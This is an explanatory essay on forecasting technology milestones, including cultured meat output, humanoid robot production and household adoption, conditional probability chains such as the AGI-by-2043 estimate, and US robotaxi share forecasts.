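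Dividing one entry in the table by another gives a rough conditional forecast. If companies pass 100,000 tonnes by 2051, the chance that they also pass a million by then is 31/46, or about two in three. The same calculation for 2031 gives only one in five. Over thirty years, then, much of the panel's doubt was about whether the industry would ever get beyond a small scale. The panel also had doubts about price, giving a 15% chance of 100,000 tonnes by 2031 at any price but only 6% at an average wholesale price below $10 a kilogram.

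The pooled figures hide large disagreements. On the questions about production volume, the highest and lowest forecasts were on average 48 percentage points apart. One panelist gave a 92% chance of passing 100,000 tonnes by 2051, twice the pooled figure, but cautioned that the technology might prove as difficult as nuclear fusion.

### Solar panels or biofuels?

Optimists about cultured meat often pointed to solar panels and batteries, whose prices had fallen steeply. The consultancy McKinsey based its projections on genome sequencing and industrial fermentation without explaining how it derived them. Pessimists pointed to genetically modified crops and biofuels, which had stayed limited. As Dullaghan and Zhang complained, neither list helps much unless its author explains why those technologies succeeded or stalled and why cultured meat should do the same.

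The same comparison could support opposite conclusions. One panelist cited solar power as a reason for pessimism. If sales reached 100,000 tonnes around 2028, they would have to grow a hundredfold, or about 78% a year, to pass 10 million tonnes by 2036. The panelist said solar had not grown that fast, despite falling costs and generous subsidies. Supporters who cite solar power are usually thinking of its price, while this panelist was thinking of its output.

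Both sides also cited insulin as a comparison. Optimists saw it as a case of technology matching or outperforming a biological system. Pessimists answered that the technologies that beat biology had found a new route to the same goal. Cars, for example, do not have legs, and modern insulin does not come from pigs. But cultured meat still depends on growing animal cells, and its makers have to supply the nutrition and protection from infection that an animal's body provides. One panelist called the animal an "existing pretty well-optimized bioreactor" that engineers would struggle to beat.

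This disagreement is more useful than the one about solar panels and biofuels because evidence can bear on it, such as the price of the nutrients that cells need and whether large tanks can stay sterile without the expense of a pharmaceutical plant. The most influential source on these questions was David Humbird's 2020 analysis of the cost of large-scale production. Panelists who trusted it were generally more pessimistic, and the most optimistic panelist did not mention it. The outside and inside views were therefore hard to separate, since panelists' judgments of the engineering influenced which past technologies they found comparable.

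### Checking a class by its growth rate

A less subjective test is to work out how fast production would have to grow and look for technologies that grew that fast. If the industry made 10 tonnes in 2021, reaching 100,000 tonnes in 2031 would require a 10,000-fold increase in ten years. The yearly factor is

(100,000 / 10)^(1/10) ≈ 2.5,

so output would have to multiply by two and a half every year for a decade. Ten tonnes was a generous starting point, because actual production was probably in the hundreds of kilograms. From 1 tonne, the factor is about 3.2.

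In *How Much Cultured Meat Will There be by 2050?*, an essay for Metaculus, Dullaghan compared growth of this kind with that of solar energy, electric cars, genetically modified crops, biofuels, margarine, nuclear fission and lithium-ion batteries. The only match he found was Tesla's car sales, which grew by 158% a year from 2011 to 2021. Tesla is a weak precedent because it is one unusually successful company rather than a whole technology, and it could use existing roads and car-industry suppliers. Dullaghan called his list quick and said he would not be surprised if a systematic search found more cases. He mentioned Geltor, a maker of animal-free collagen, whose reported fermentation volume had grown about tenfold a year for two years.

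The deadline matters a lot. Growing from 10 tonnes in 2021 to 100,000 in 2051 would require output to rise by only about 36% a year. Many more technologies would pass that test, although sustaining that rate for thirty years is still hard.

Even forecasters who use growth rates can make mistakes with them. One panelist quoted by Dullaghan and Zhang gave a 27% chance of passing 1 million tonnes by 2051, and described sales reaching 100,000 tonnes by 2045 and then growing by 15% a year. That would put 2051 sales at about 230,000 tonnes. Reaching a million would take growth of about 47% a year.

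The growth test also casts doubt on consultancies' projections from that time. By Dullaghan's calculations, reports from AT Kearney, McKinsey and BCG implied 1,000 to 90,000 tonnes in 2025 and 116,000 to 3.5 million tonnes in 2030. He could not follow how the firms reached these figures, and treated them as upper limits.

### An assumption about AI

All the forecasts were conditional on there being no transformative AI before the deadline, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. The panel therefore gave a 46% chance of passing 100,000 tonnes by 2051 if no such AI exists by then. Turning this into an unconditional forecast requires an AGI timeline and an estimate of how AI would affect production.

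Readers could easily miss this condition. When a commenter objected that taking AGI timelines into account would give very different estimates, Zhang replied that the condition was important and that he had been wrong to leave it in the methods section. Dullaghan then added it to the summary. But the summary in Rethink Priorities' own copy of the report, *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*, gives the 54% chance of production staying below 100,000 tonnes without the condition.

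Zhang nevertheless defended the assumption. The forecasts were mainly for funders, and he argued that a donor gains little by paying for cultured meat research in a future where AGI makes the problem irrelevant. That is a sensible reason for donors to want a forecast conditional on that assumption, but someone who wants to know how much cultured meat there will be needs an unconditional one.

### The 2025 reviews

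The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two people to review the forecasts. David Manheim, an economist and forecaster, wrote *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"* (2025), and Estere Seinkmane, a biologist who works on growing food from cells, wrote *Evaluation 2* (2025). They rated the work 85 and 70 out of 100, but both thought it was too pessimistic.

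Manheim considered the sample too small for firm conclusions, especially with only one specialist. He also regretted that the panelists couldn't discuss and update their forecasts, which makes superforecasters more accurate. His most serious statistical objection concerned the 9% chance of passing 50 million tonnes by 2051. Two forecasters had put it above 40%. If both had said exactly 40%, the other six would have needed a typical answer of about 5% for the geometric method to produce 9%, and a simple average of all eight would have been around 14% or more. Neither method is wrong, but a single pooled figure hides the gap between the two high forecasts and the rest.

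He also found a unit error in the reading material. A table overstated one study's price for FGF2, a protein that makes cells multiply, by a factor of 1,000. The study's price was about three times Humbird's, but the table made it look about 3,000 times as high. Dullaghan and Zhang replied that this looked like a typo that might have had a small influence, though it was unclear which panelists had read the material. They had already reported a separate mistake of their own, in a question about the cost of amino acids, which may also have biased the answers.

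Manheim mainly criticized the framing. The forecasts drew on cost analyses of mass-market meat, while new products often start as luxuries. Tesla sold an expensive sports car before it sold family cars, and a cultured meat company could survive on foie gras while its costs came down. He also objected to treating the cost analyses as predictions, because they calculate what production would cost under stated assumptions, and their highest prices were based on what inputs cost at the time. He thought 46% was far too low for 2051 but agreed that sales would probably not reach 100,000 tonnes by 2031.

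It is reasonable to add products that began as luxuries to the reference classes, but this comparison needs the same scrutiny as the one with solar panels, because many luxury products remain luxuries. The Tesla comparison holds only if making expensive cultured meat at larger scale would lower the cost of the cheap kind, and Manheim treats this as an open question.

Seinkmane thought the forecasts had become outdated. By 2025, regulators had approved at least eight products, companies claimed costs below $20 a kilogram, and the field had raised more than $3 billion in total. She also believed it had well over 250 researchers, a level the panel had given the field only a 52% chance of reaching by 2036. The panel also used Humbird's amino acid prices, which a December 2025 report listed by The Unjournal's *Pivotal Questions Initiative* found to be two to ten times too high. The report came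 from the Good Food Institute (GFI), a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to farmed meat.

These developments matter, but they mostly concern inputs and costs. Zhang had said in advance that credible evidence of prices below $100 a kilogram within about three years would count moderately against Humbird's model. Companies' claims now go well beyond that, but the companies have a financial interest in them. Dullaghan had instead asked for a public demonstration of a batch of more than 1,000 tonnes within two years, and Manheim confirmed that this had not happened after three. The panelists' answers showed no significant correlation between the number of researchers they expected and the amount of production they expected, so a larger field is weak evidence of larger output.

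Manheim was also concerned that the report had reduced donations to the field and so helped make its own forecast come true. This is a problem for any forecast that funders read. The size of the effect is hard to judge because venture capital for cultured meat was also shrinking.

### Production in 2026

Cultured meat remains far below the panel's lowest threshold. According to GFI's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026), the Australian company Vow has the world's largest facility, where it grows Japanese quail cells in 35,000 liters of bioreactor capacity. Vow made more than 1,200 pounds in one week, which FoodNavigator's *Cell-cultured meat gains traction with regulatory wins and scaleups* (2025) describes as one of the largest production runs to date. The same output every week would come to about 28 tonnes a year.

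Estimates of what Vow could produce vary. Fast Company's *Weird Meat* reports that the company expected about 100 tonnes a year from its two large reactors, while the Australian Museum's *Startup putting lab-grown meat on more Aussie plates* puts the capacity of the main reactor alone at 250 tonnes a year. A company may run a plant below capacity if it cannot sell the meat at a profit. Even at 250 tonnes each, producing 100,000 tonnes a year would take 400 such reactors. In Britain, Plant Based News' *Meatly Is Building Europe's Largest Cultivated Meat Factory In London* describes a planned plant with one 20,000-liter bioreactor, about the size of Vow's largest.

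Even the lowest of the consultancies' projections for 2025, 1,000 tonnes, was therefore very likely too high. The panel's forecasts for 2031 are still open, but the growth they require has become harder to achieve. If world sales were 100 tonnes in 2026, they would have to grow about four-fold each year to reach 100,000 tonnes in 2031. In 2021, growing 2.5-fold each year would have been enough, even starting from 10 tonnes.

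Investment has also fallen, from $139 million in 2024 to $73.9 million in 2025, according to GFI, which counts 142 specialized companies, down from 155. FoodIngredientsFirst's *A very good time to invest* (2026) reports the closure of two prominent companies, Believer Meats and Meatable, and bans in Italy and Hungary. It also quotes the head of the French producer Parima, who says his company has gone from making grams to making tonnes in seven years. A company that starts from such a small base can grow that quickly and still produce far less than 100,000 tonnes.

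Several American states have also restricted cultured meat. Food Engineering's *Cultured Meat Faces Old and New Obstacles* lists bans in Alabama, Florida, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas, and a two-year moratorium in Indiana. Dullaghan and Zhang asked their panel about street protests and consumers' willingness to try the product, but not about bans. The outside view should guard against such omissions. A forecaster who had asked why genetically modified crops spread so unevenly would have found that political opposition was one cause, and could have allowed for it without predicting which governments would act.

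Later forecasters expect much smaller volumes for this decade than the consultancies did. In late 2025, the Metaculus page for Dullaghan's *How many metric tons of ≥51% cultured meat will be sold* (2022) also showed a forecast from 25 people of 3,386 tonnes in 2030 for products that are at least 20% cultured. The page for its companion, *How many metric tons of ≥20% cultured meat will be sold* (2022), showed a forecast of only 15 tonnes for products that are at least 51% cultured and cost under $10 a kilogram. Under the resolution rules in *PQs*, each date stands for a five-year average, so the 2030 figures cover 2026 to 2030, and sales in 2030 itself could be higher.

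Forecasts of capacity were more optimistic. In February 2025, the 47 people answering Metaculus' *What will be the largest cultivated meat production capacity* expected the largest single facility to have a capacity of 13,300 tonnes a year by January 2030. That is more than 50 times the higher estimate for Vow's main reactor. Dullaghan's summary of companies' plans implies that a full facility takes two to five years to build, so work on a plant of that size would have to start soon.

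## The growth rate and the conditions a milestone requires

The growth test that Dullaghan applied to cultured meat works for any product if a forecaster knows current output and the output the milestone requires. For young industries, forecasters usually count doublings. The result depends heavily on the doubling time they choose, and it assumes that people will want the product and that someone can make it. Some forecasters therefore list the conditions that must hold and multiply their probabilities, but this method also has pitfalls.

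### Counting the doublings

The number of doublings between two levels is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Multiplying it by the doubling time gives the wait:

years to target = doubling time × log₂(target / present level).

The United States had 134.8 million households in 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Households* (2025). A tenth of that is about 13.5 million, slightly more than the round figure of 13 million. In an April 2026 study for the research organization Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Going from 16,000 to either 13 million or 13.5 million takes about 9.7 doublings.

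| Doubling time | World output reaches 13.5 million a year | 10% of US homes have a robot, if one robot in ten goes to a US home |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2030 | 2031 |
| 10 months | 2033 | 2035 |
| 3 years | 2054 | 2057 |

The trend is six months for humanoids from 2022 to 2025 and ten months for quadrupeds (four-legged robots). The average for all the robots in the study, which also covers robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones, is roughly three years.

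The middle column is only a rough guide to the household milestone, because it counts robots made for any use, anywhere in the world. The right-hand column shows the number of robots in American homes, assuming that one robot in ten goes to an American home that has none (an invented share) and that none wear out. It includes robots from earlier years, which add the most when growth is slow. If output multiplies by f every year, the total made so far is f / (f − 1) times the latest year's output, or 1.3 times with a six-month doubling time and almost 5 times with a three-year one.

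The date depends much less on the starting figure than on the doubling time. The research firm Interact Analysis puts 2025 production at more than 20,000. Starting from 20,000 would bring the date forward by a third of a doubling, or about two months at the fastest rate. Lengthening the doubling time from six months to ten would delay the date by three years.

Growth remained fast in 2026. Counterpoint Research, cited in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), counted over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, almost four times as many as a year earlier, and expected more than 50,000 for the full year. Compared with Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025, that full-year forecast implies a doubling time of a little over seven months. Shipments had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台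 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

Longer-range projections assume that growth will slow. Bank of America's forecast for 2026 to 2030 implies a doubling time of about 13 months. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026) reports that the research firm Smart Analytics Global expects 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months. If output kept growing at those rates after 2030, it would reach 13.5 million a year in about 2034 on the bank's figures and 2036 on the research firm's.

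### Why early growth misleads

In an extreme example, *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese manufacturer's claim that its total output of personal robots doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 in 14 days. Those two totals are consistent with both continued doubling and a constant production rate. The total would reach 13.5 million in about five months if it kept doubling every two weeks, but would take more than a century if the company kept making 5,000 robots every two weeks.

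Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month trend for humanoids for a similar reason. A manufacturer can go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand much more easily than from 500,000 to a million. They also point out that most current humanoids can do little useful work, so customers mainly buy them for research or marketing. Interact Analysis found that production rose tenfold in 2025, while real-world use grew by only 10%.

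The customers may be changing. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth in humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter of 2026 to parks, shops and other public places, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). One Chinese theme-park operator was expected to have about 1,000 robots from the manufacturer AgiBot by the end of the year. These are real uses, but a robot can greet visitors without being able to do housework, so these sales are little evidence of demand from households.

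Still, Denain and Rivière give the trend some weight. Humanoids are growing faster than many products did at a similar stage, and manufacturers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines. If the robots become useful, further investment could keep growth high.

Even growth from genuine demand slows as the number of people without the product shrinks. On a logistic curve with a final share K and an early growth rate r, the growth rate at any moment is

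r × (1 − share / K).

When ownership is close to zero, the bracket is close to 1, so the doubling time is about 0.69 / r. When ownership reaches half its final level, the growth rate has fallen by half.

Early data contain almost no information about K. Two hypothetical products each start in 0.01% of homes, and their adoption at first doubles every ten months, but one will level off at 60% of homes and the other at 2%. After two years they are in 0.053% and 0.052% of homes, a difference no ordinary survey could detect. After ten years they are in 24% and 1.9%.

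A little algebra shows how much this slowing matters for a milestone. Compared with pure exponential growth from the same tiny start, the logistic curve reaches a share s later by

doubling time × log₂(1 / (1 − s/K)).

Flattening delays a 10% milestone by about a quarter of a doubling time if the final share, K, is 60%, by one doubling time if K is 20%, and by three and a half if K is 11%. If K is 10% or less, the product never reaches the milestone. For a product that will eventually reach most homes, flattening hardly affects when it reaches 10% of homes. The main danger in extending early growth is therefore that the final share might lie below the milestone.

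The formula also leaves out manufacturing capacity. At its fastest, a product with a final share of 60% and an early doubling time of ten months would enter about 17 million additional American homes a year. That is about a thousand times the number of humanoid robots manufacturers made worldwide in 2025.

### Growth after a sudden rise in demand

Denain and Rivière ask how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Demand for the robots would then be almost unlimited, and manufacturers would no longer be short of money. For comparison, Denain and Rivière look at how much production sped up after past demand shocks, most of them wars. The last column below is the yearly growth factor after each shock divided by the factor before it.

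| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
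| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that shocks multiply the growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Synthetic rubber and drones fall outside that range, although Denain and Rivière mention drones as an example in their summary. Rubber is a poor comparison because the industry started from almost nothing, and even with wartime urgency and government money it took four years to build. The drone figure is harder to dismiss because drones are a recent product that workshops could make without large factories.

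To apply the range to humanoids, Denain and Rivière assume that growth slows to a nine-month doubling time, or a factor of 2.5 a year, and that output reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when the shock arrives. The shock would raise the yearly factor to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years, output would be roughly 9 to 34 million a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030. The drone ratio would give only about 5 million, and the rubber ratio more than 300 million.

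These precedents may be too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. A machine that could replace much of the world's manual labor would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so companies would have stronger reasons to expand. But wartime governments could order car factories to make weapons, an advantage robot manufacturers may not have.

### Factories and parts

Denain and Rivière look at factories and components to identify what would stop production from growing faster, which estimates from past shocks do not show. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes at least two years, but converting an existing car plant can take 6 to 10 months.

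Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. Although large for one industry, these requirements are small relative to the world economy.

The floor space estimate is based partly on RoboFab, a plant owned by the American company Agility. RoboFab makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and aims to make 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of that target, which would give it about the same output per square foot as a car factory. At RoboFab's current rate, making 10 million robots would require at least twelve times the estimated space. A new factory should become more productive, but no humanoid factory has yet reached the output per square foot that the estimate assumes.

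Parts are a tighter limit, especially precision reducers. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each robot in the study's parts list needs six of that type, so

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

A second type, the cycloidal reducer, gives the same ceiling. That ceiling assumes that every suitable reducer goes to humanoids, so the practical limit is lower.

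Five doublings from 2025 output would bring production to this ceiling. The remaining 4.7 doublings, to 13.5 million humanoids, would require 27 times as many reducers. By the study's figures, that output would also exceed the current supply of several other parts, including torque sensors and servo motors. The study estimates that there are enough torque sensors for 1.25 million humanoids and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. Both figures are probably too low because public production data are scarce.

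Reducer factories can expand because they do not need the extreme cleanliness of chip factories, and Chinese suppliers are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a demand shock could raise it by a factor of 10 to 30. Better hands would offset some of this growth. Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and if other manufacturers followed, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers. Warehouse robots can often do without such hands, and better software has sometimes made up for simple grippers. It is less clear whether simple grippers and better software would be enough for a robot that does several kinds of housework.

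Company targets look ambitious by comparison. Tesla started making Optimus robots at its Fremont factory in 2026, and Elon Musk aims to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*. That is about a million a year, twice as many as the present supply of reducers allows worldwide. Musk also warned investors that growth would be slow, and the robots made in 2026 were to stay inside Tesla for testing and data collection.

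Denain and Rivière combine these constraints to estimate how many humanoids a year manufacturers could be making by the end of 2030 if the demand shock came at the end of 2027. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. These are rates at the end of 2030, and most of 2028 would go into building capacity, so the total made by then would be less than three years' output at that rate. Even in the plausible range, 10% of American homes could have a humanoid by the end of 2030 only if nearly every one in the world went to them, and probably not even then.

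All these estimates assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. They leave out robots that help build more robots and any changes a superintelligent AI might bring. The ranges are therefore most useful if AGI has not yet transformed manufacturing.

### Forecasts of robot production

Epoch AI and Metaculus published a series of forecasting questions alongside the study. By October 2026, 21 people answering a list of questions by the Metaculus user exmateriae had given a 60% chance that a state or organization would launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031. Another 11 expected Chinese manufacturers to account for 67% of precision reducer shipments by the end of 2030. These forecasts suggest that money and parts may become available, but they don't cover how many robots people will buy.

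An older Metaculus question, closer to the milestone, asked how many humanoids would be sold worldwide for domestic tasks before 2031. In November 2024, 17 forecasters gave a middle estimate of 4.7 million and a 25% chance of more than 11.3 million. Even the higher figure, which covers every country, is below the 13.5 million needed for the American milestone, so the forecast implies a much less than 25% chance of reaching it by the end of 2030. A later group's middle estimate was lower, at 3.47 million.

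Others expect a longer wait. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion of how soon AI could run an economy alone, includes an estimate that going from a working prototype to 100 million or more robots would take 10 to 20 years, because building factories and getting approval take time. Fortune calls the household humanoid "a 2040s story", with humanoids working in warehouses and factories for years first.

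### Conditions that must all hold

A forecaster can also start by listing the conditions a milestone requires. For the household robot, five seem necessary: it must be capable enough, ordinary families must be able to afford it, regulators must allow it, factories must be able to make it, and people must want one.

Rivière and Denain found in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) that robots already deliver food and move goods around warehouses, but still do most household tasks only in the laboratory. Folding laundry and tidying were closest to real use, because robots had done both in homes they had not seen before. No robot had completed a whole recipe such as pasta or salad. Speed matters less than reliability, since a slow robot can work while its owner is out.

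Rivière and Denain think that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large consumer market even at about $20,000. Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance to a general-purpose robot under that price before 2030, up from 45% in October 2025. But the same robot has to be both cheap enough and reliable enough.

Regulators could delay the deployment of even a good robot. An ninh Thủ đô reports that in late July 2026 the US government banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and quadruped robots and related parts, citing national security and cybersecurity. China accounted for 77.9% of world humanoid shipments in the first half of the year, according to data from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). A broad and lasting ban would cut American households off from most of the current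 supply and probably raise prices.

Demand is the least certain condition. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* describes the market for humanoid robots as almost entirely hypothetical, with projections that depend on a capable, efficient and safe robot that does not yet exist. Robot vacuum cleaners have sold well despite doing only one job, which suggests that people would welcome more help from robots, but they might not pay $20,000 for it.

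Suppose a forecaster gives each condition a 70% chance of holding in time. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17%.

A forecaster can consider every condition likely and still consider the milestone unlikely. An earlier deadline strengthens this effect because it lowers the probability of every condition. If each of five conditions had only a 50% chance of holding by an earlier year, the product would be about 3%.

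Multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities is correct only if meeting one condition doesn't change the chances of meeting the others. Otherwise, each later probability has to be estimated assuming the earlier conditions were met, and it can differ greatly from the probability a forecaster would give that condition alone.

For example, suppose that in half of all possible worlds each condition has a 90% chance, and in the other half a 50% chance. The average is still 70%. Within each kind of world the conditions are independent, so the joint probability is

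0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 31%.

This is almost twice the first answer. Each success makes it more likely that the forecaster is in a favorable world, so the conditional chances rise from 70% for the first condition to 76%, 81%, 84% and 87% for the next four. A forecaster who uses 70% for all five conditions ignores the evidence from earlier successes.

Household robots have several possible shared causes of this kind. Large sales would pay for research that improves capability and for factories that lower prices. A serious accident could hurt both approval and demand. AGI could help with software, design and manufacturing at once.

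If five conditions each have a 70% chance of holding, the probability that all five hold could be anywhere from zero to 70%. It is 70% if they always hold or fail together, and could in principle be zero if they tend to exclude one another. A forecaster who multiplies the five numbers without discussing how the conditions are related therefore leaves out much of the forecast.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

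The best-known use of this method in AI forecasting is an essay by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require deployment at scale, so they were forecasting a deployment milestone.

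They split it into ten steps and estimated the chance of each by 2043, given the earlier ones.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for work equal to a human's | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
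| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of all ten steps gives 0.4%. The five technical and industrial steps alone give about 1%, and the other five give 38%. Wars and regulation therefore lower the estimate much less than the cost of computing and the speed of learning do.

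Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They identify two errors that could make the result unfair: overlooking other routes to the goal, and using unconditional probabilities where the method needs conditional ones. They say they avoided both. Their steps do not depend on a particular kind of algorithm, and they assume that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today. Conditioning also lowers some of their estimates, because they expect progress toward AGI to provoke regulation and war.

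This defense answers the simplest version of the objection. They did consider dependence, and they were right that it can lower a joint probability as well as raise it. But it is very hard to judge the ninth step as if eight demanding ones had already succeeded, without drifting back to present conditions. The steps also share a deadline, so the odds of each depend on when the earlier ones succeed, which a single percentage per step doesn't show. If researchers find the algorithms in 2030, thirteen years remain for the other steps, but if they find them in 2041, only two remain.

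Critics also objected that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. One compared the essay's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities exceeds its average. If the quantities are independent and have bell-shaped distributions, that chance is one half, because a high value for one can offset a low value for another. Requiring each quantity to exceed its own average would give only 1/32, or about 3%. Similarly, much better algorithms could make expensive hardware unnecessary. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer do combine software needs and hardware progress in their 16% estimate, so the comparison is not entirely fair to that step, but it is a stronger objection to the list as a whole.

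Because of this structure, changing any one number also has little effect on the conclusion. A reader who raises the probability of the cost step from 16% to 80% still gets an overall probability of only 2%. To reach 10%, the ten steps would need a typical probability of about 79%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders present this as evidence that their conclusion is robust, but a list with too many separate steps would produce the same result. The outcome can't settle the dispute until 2043, unless transformative AGI arrives earlier.

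For household robots, the same criticism means that the five conditions should not have rigid thresholds. A robot that did all the housework could succeed at $30,000, and one that only folded laundry might succeed at $3,000. There may also be more than one way to meet a condition. If outright sale has a 50% chance of making robots affordable and monthly rental has a 40% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

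1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 70%.

Forecasters who combine conditions with growth rates also risk counting the same doubt twice. Suppose someone gives a 31% chance that all five conditions will hold by 2032, and a 40% chance that ownership then grows fast enough to reach a tenth of homes by 2040. Multiplying these gives about 12%. The calculation is sound if the 40% comes from products that already had willing buyers and working factories. But if it comes from a class that includes products that failed for lack of buyers, the 40% already includes some of the doubt about demand, so 12% is too low.

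## Forecasts of robotaxi use in the United States

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, are further along in deployment than household humanoids. People in some American cities already use them every day, but they provide a tiny share of the country's rides. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how large that share would be in 2027 and 2030. One of the superforecasters, Dan Mayland, later explained his answer step by step. There are now enough figures to judge how accurate the forecasts have been so far.

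### The panel and its question

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. It found computer scientists, for example, through highly cited work and top-rated conference papers. People who agree to take part may differ from those who don't, so the institute weights the answers to match the group it wanted to reach. The weighting made little difference to the main results. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the same questions. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about twice as long as the median expert.

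When a question asks for a quantity, panelists give a median and also a 25th and a 75th percentile. For example, a panelist thinks there is a 75% chance that the outcome will be above their 25th percentile. If x is the forecast for quantile q and y is the outcome, the penalty is

q × (y − x) when y is above x,

(1 − q) × (x − y) when y is below x.

For a median, q is 0.5, so the score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. For a 75th percentile, it penalizes underestimates three times as heavily per point as overestimates. As with the Brier score, forecasters get the best expected score by answering honestly, and the institute awards prizes for accuracy.

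For the robotaxi question, forecasters estimated what percentage of US ride-hailing trips would be in vehicles at "SAE Level 4 or above". SAE is an engineering organization that publishes standards for automated driving. A Level 4 car needs no human help while its automated features are on, but those features may work only in certain places or conditions. The institute will use company reports to determine the answer if they are good enough, and otherwise it will consult at least three outside experts.

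Nobody publishes the current share, so the institute estimated it. Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was the only American provider at the time:

36,000 Waymo rides a day / 13,600,000 ride-hailing trips a day ≈ 0.27%.

The institute presented this as the share in the last quarter of 2024, but the Waymo figure came from April 2025, when the company reported 250,000 paid rides a week. Only the total number of trips was an estimate for 2024.

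### How Mayland reached his forecast

Mayland first checked the wording, including what counted as ride-hailing and whether SAE often changed its definitions, since a new definition of Level 4 could change the outcome even if robotaxi use stayed the same. He then checked the baseline and wondered whether Tesla, Uber and Lyft would publish their numbers as openly as Waymo did.

Next he read about Waymo's history and looked at how quickly other technologies had spread, which is why he placed robotaxis near the start of the S-curve's steep part. From Waymo's figures and an analysis by the bank Goldman Sachs, he took a growth rate of one doubling a year. Three doublings from 2024 lead to 2027, and six lead to 2030:

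0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2%,

0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3%.

These are exactly his two median forecasts. His other considerations persuaded him to stay with the trend.

| Median forecast | 2027 | 2030 | Yearly growth factor to 2027 | Yearly growth factor, 2027 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.3% | 20% | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Public | 5% | 12% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Mayland | 2.2% | 17.3% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

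To reach the experts' median forecast for 2027, the share would have to triple every year. It would then need to grow by only 40% a year to reach their 2030 median of 20%. The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps no individual expert expected this exact path. Mayland's forecast was far below the experts' median for 2027 but almost level with it for 2030. His 2030 forecast was more than twice the superforecasters' median because he expected the doubling to continue and they did not.

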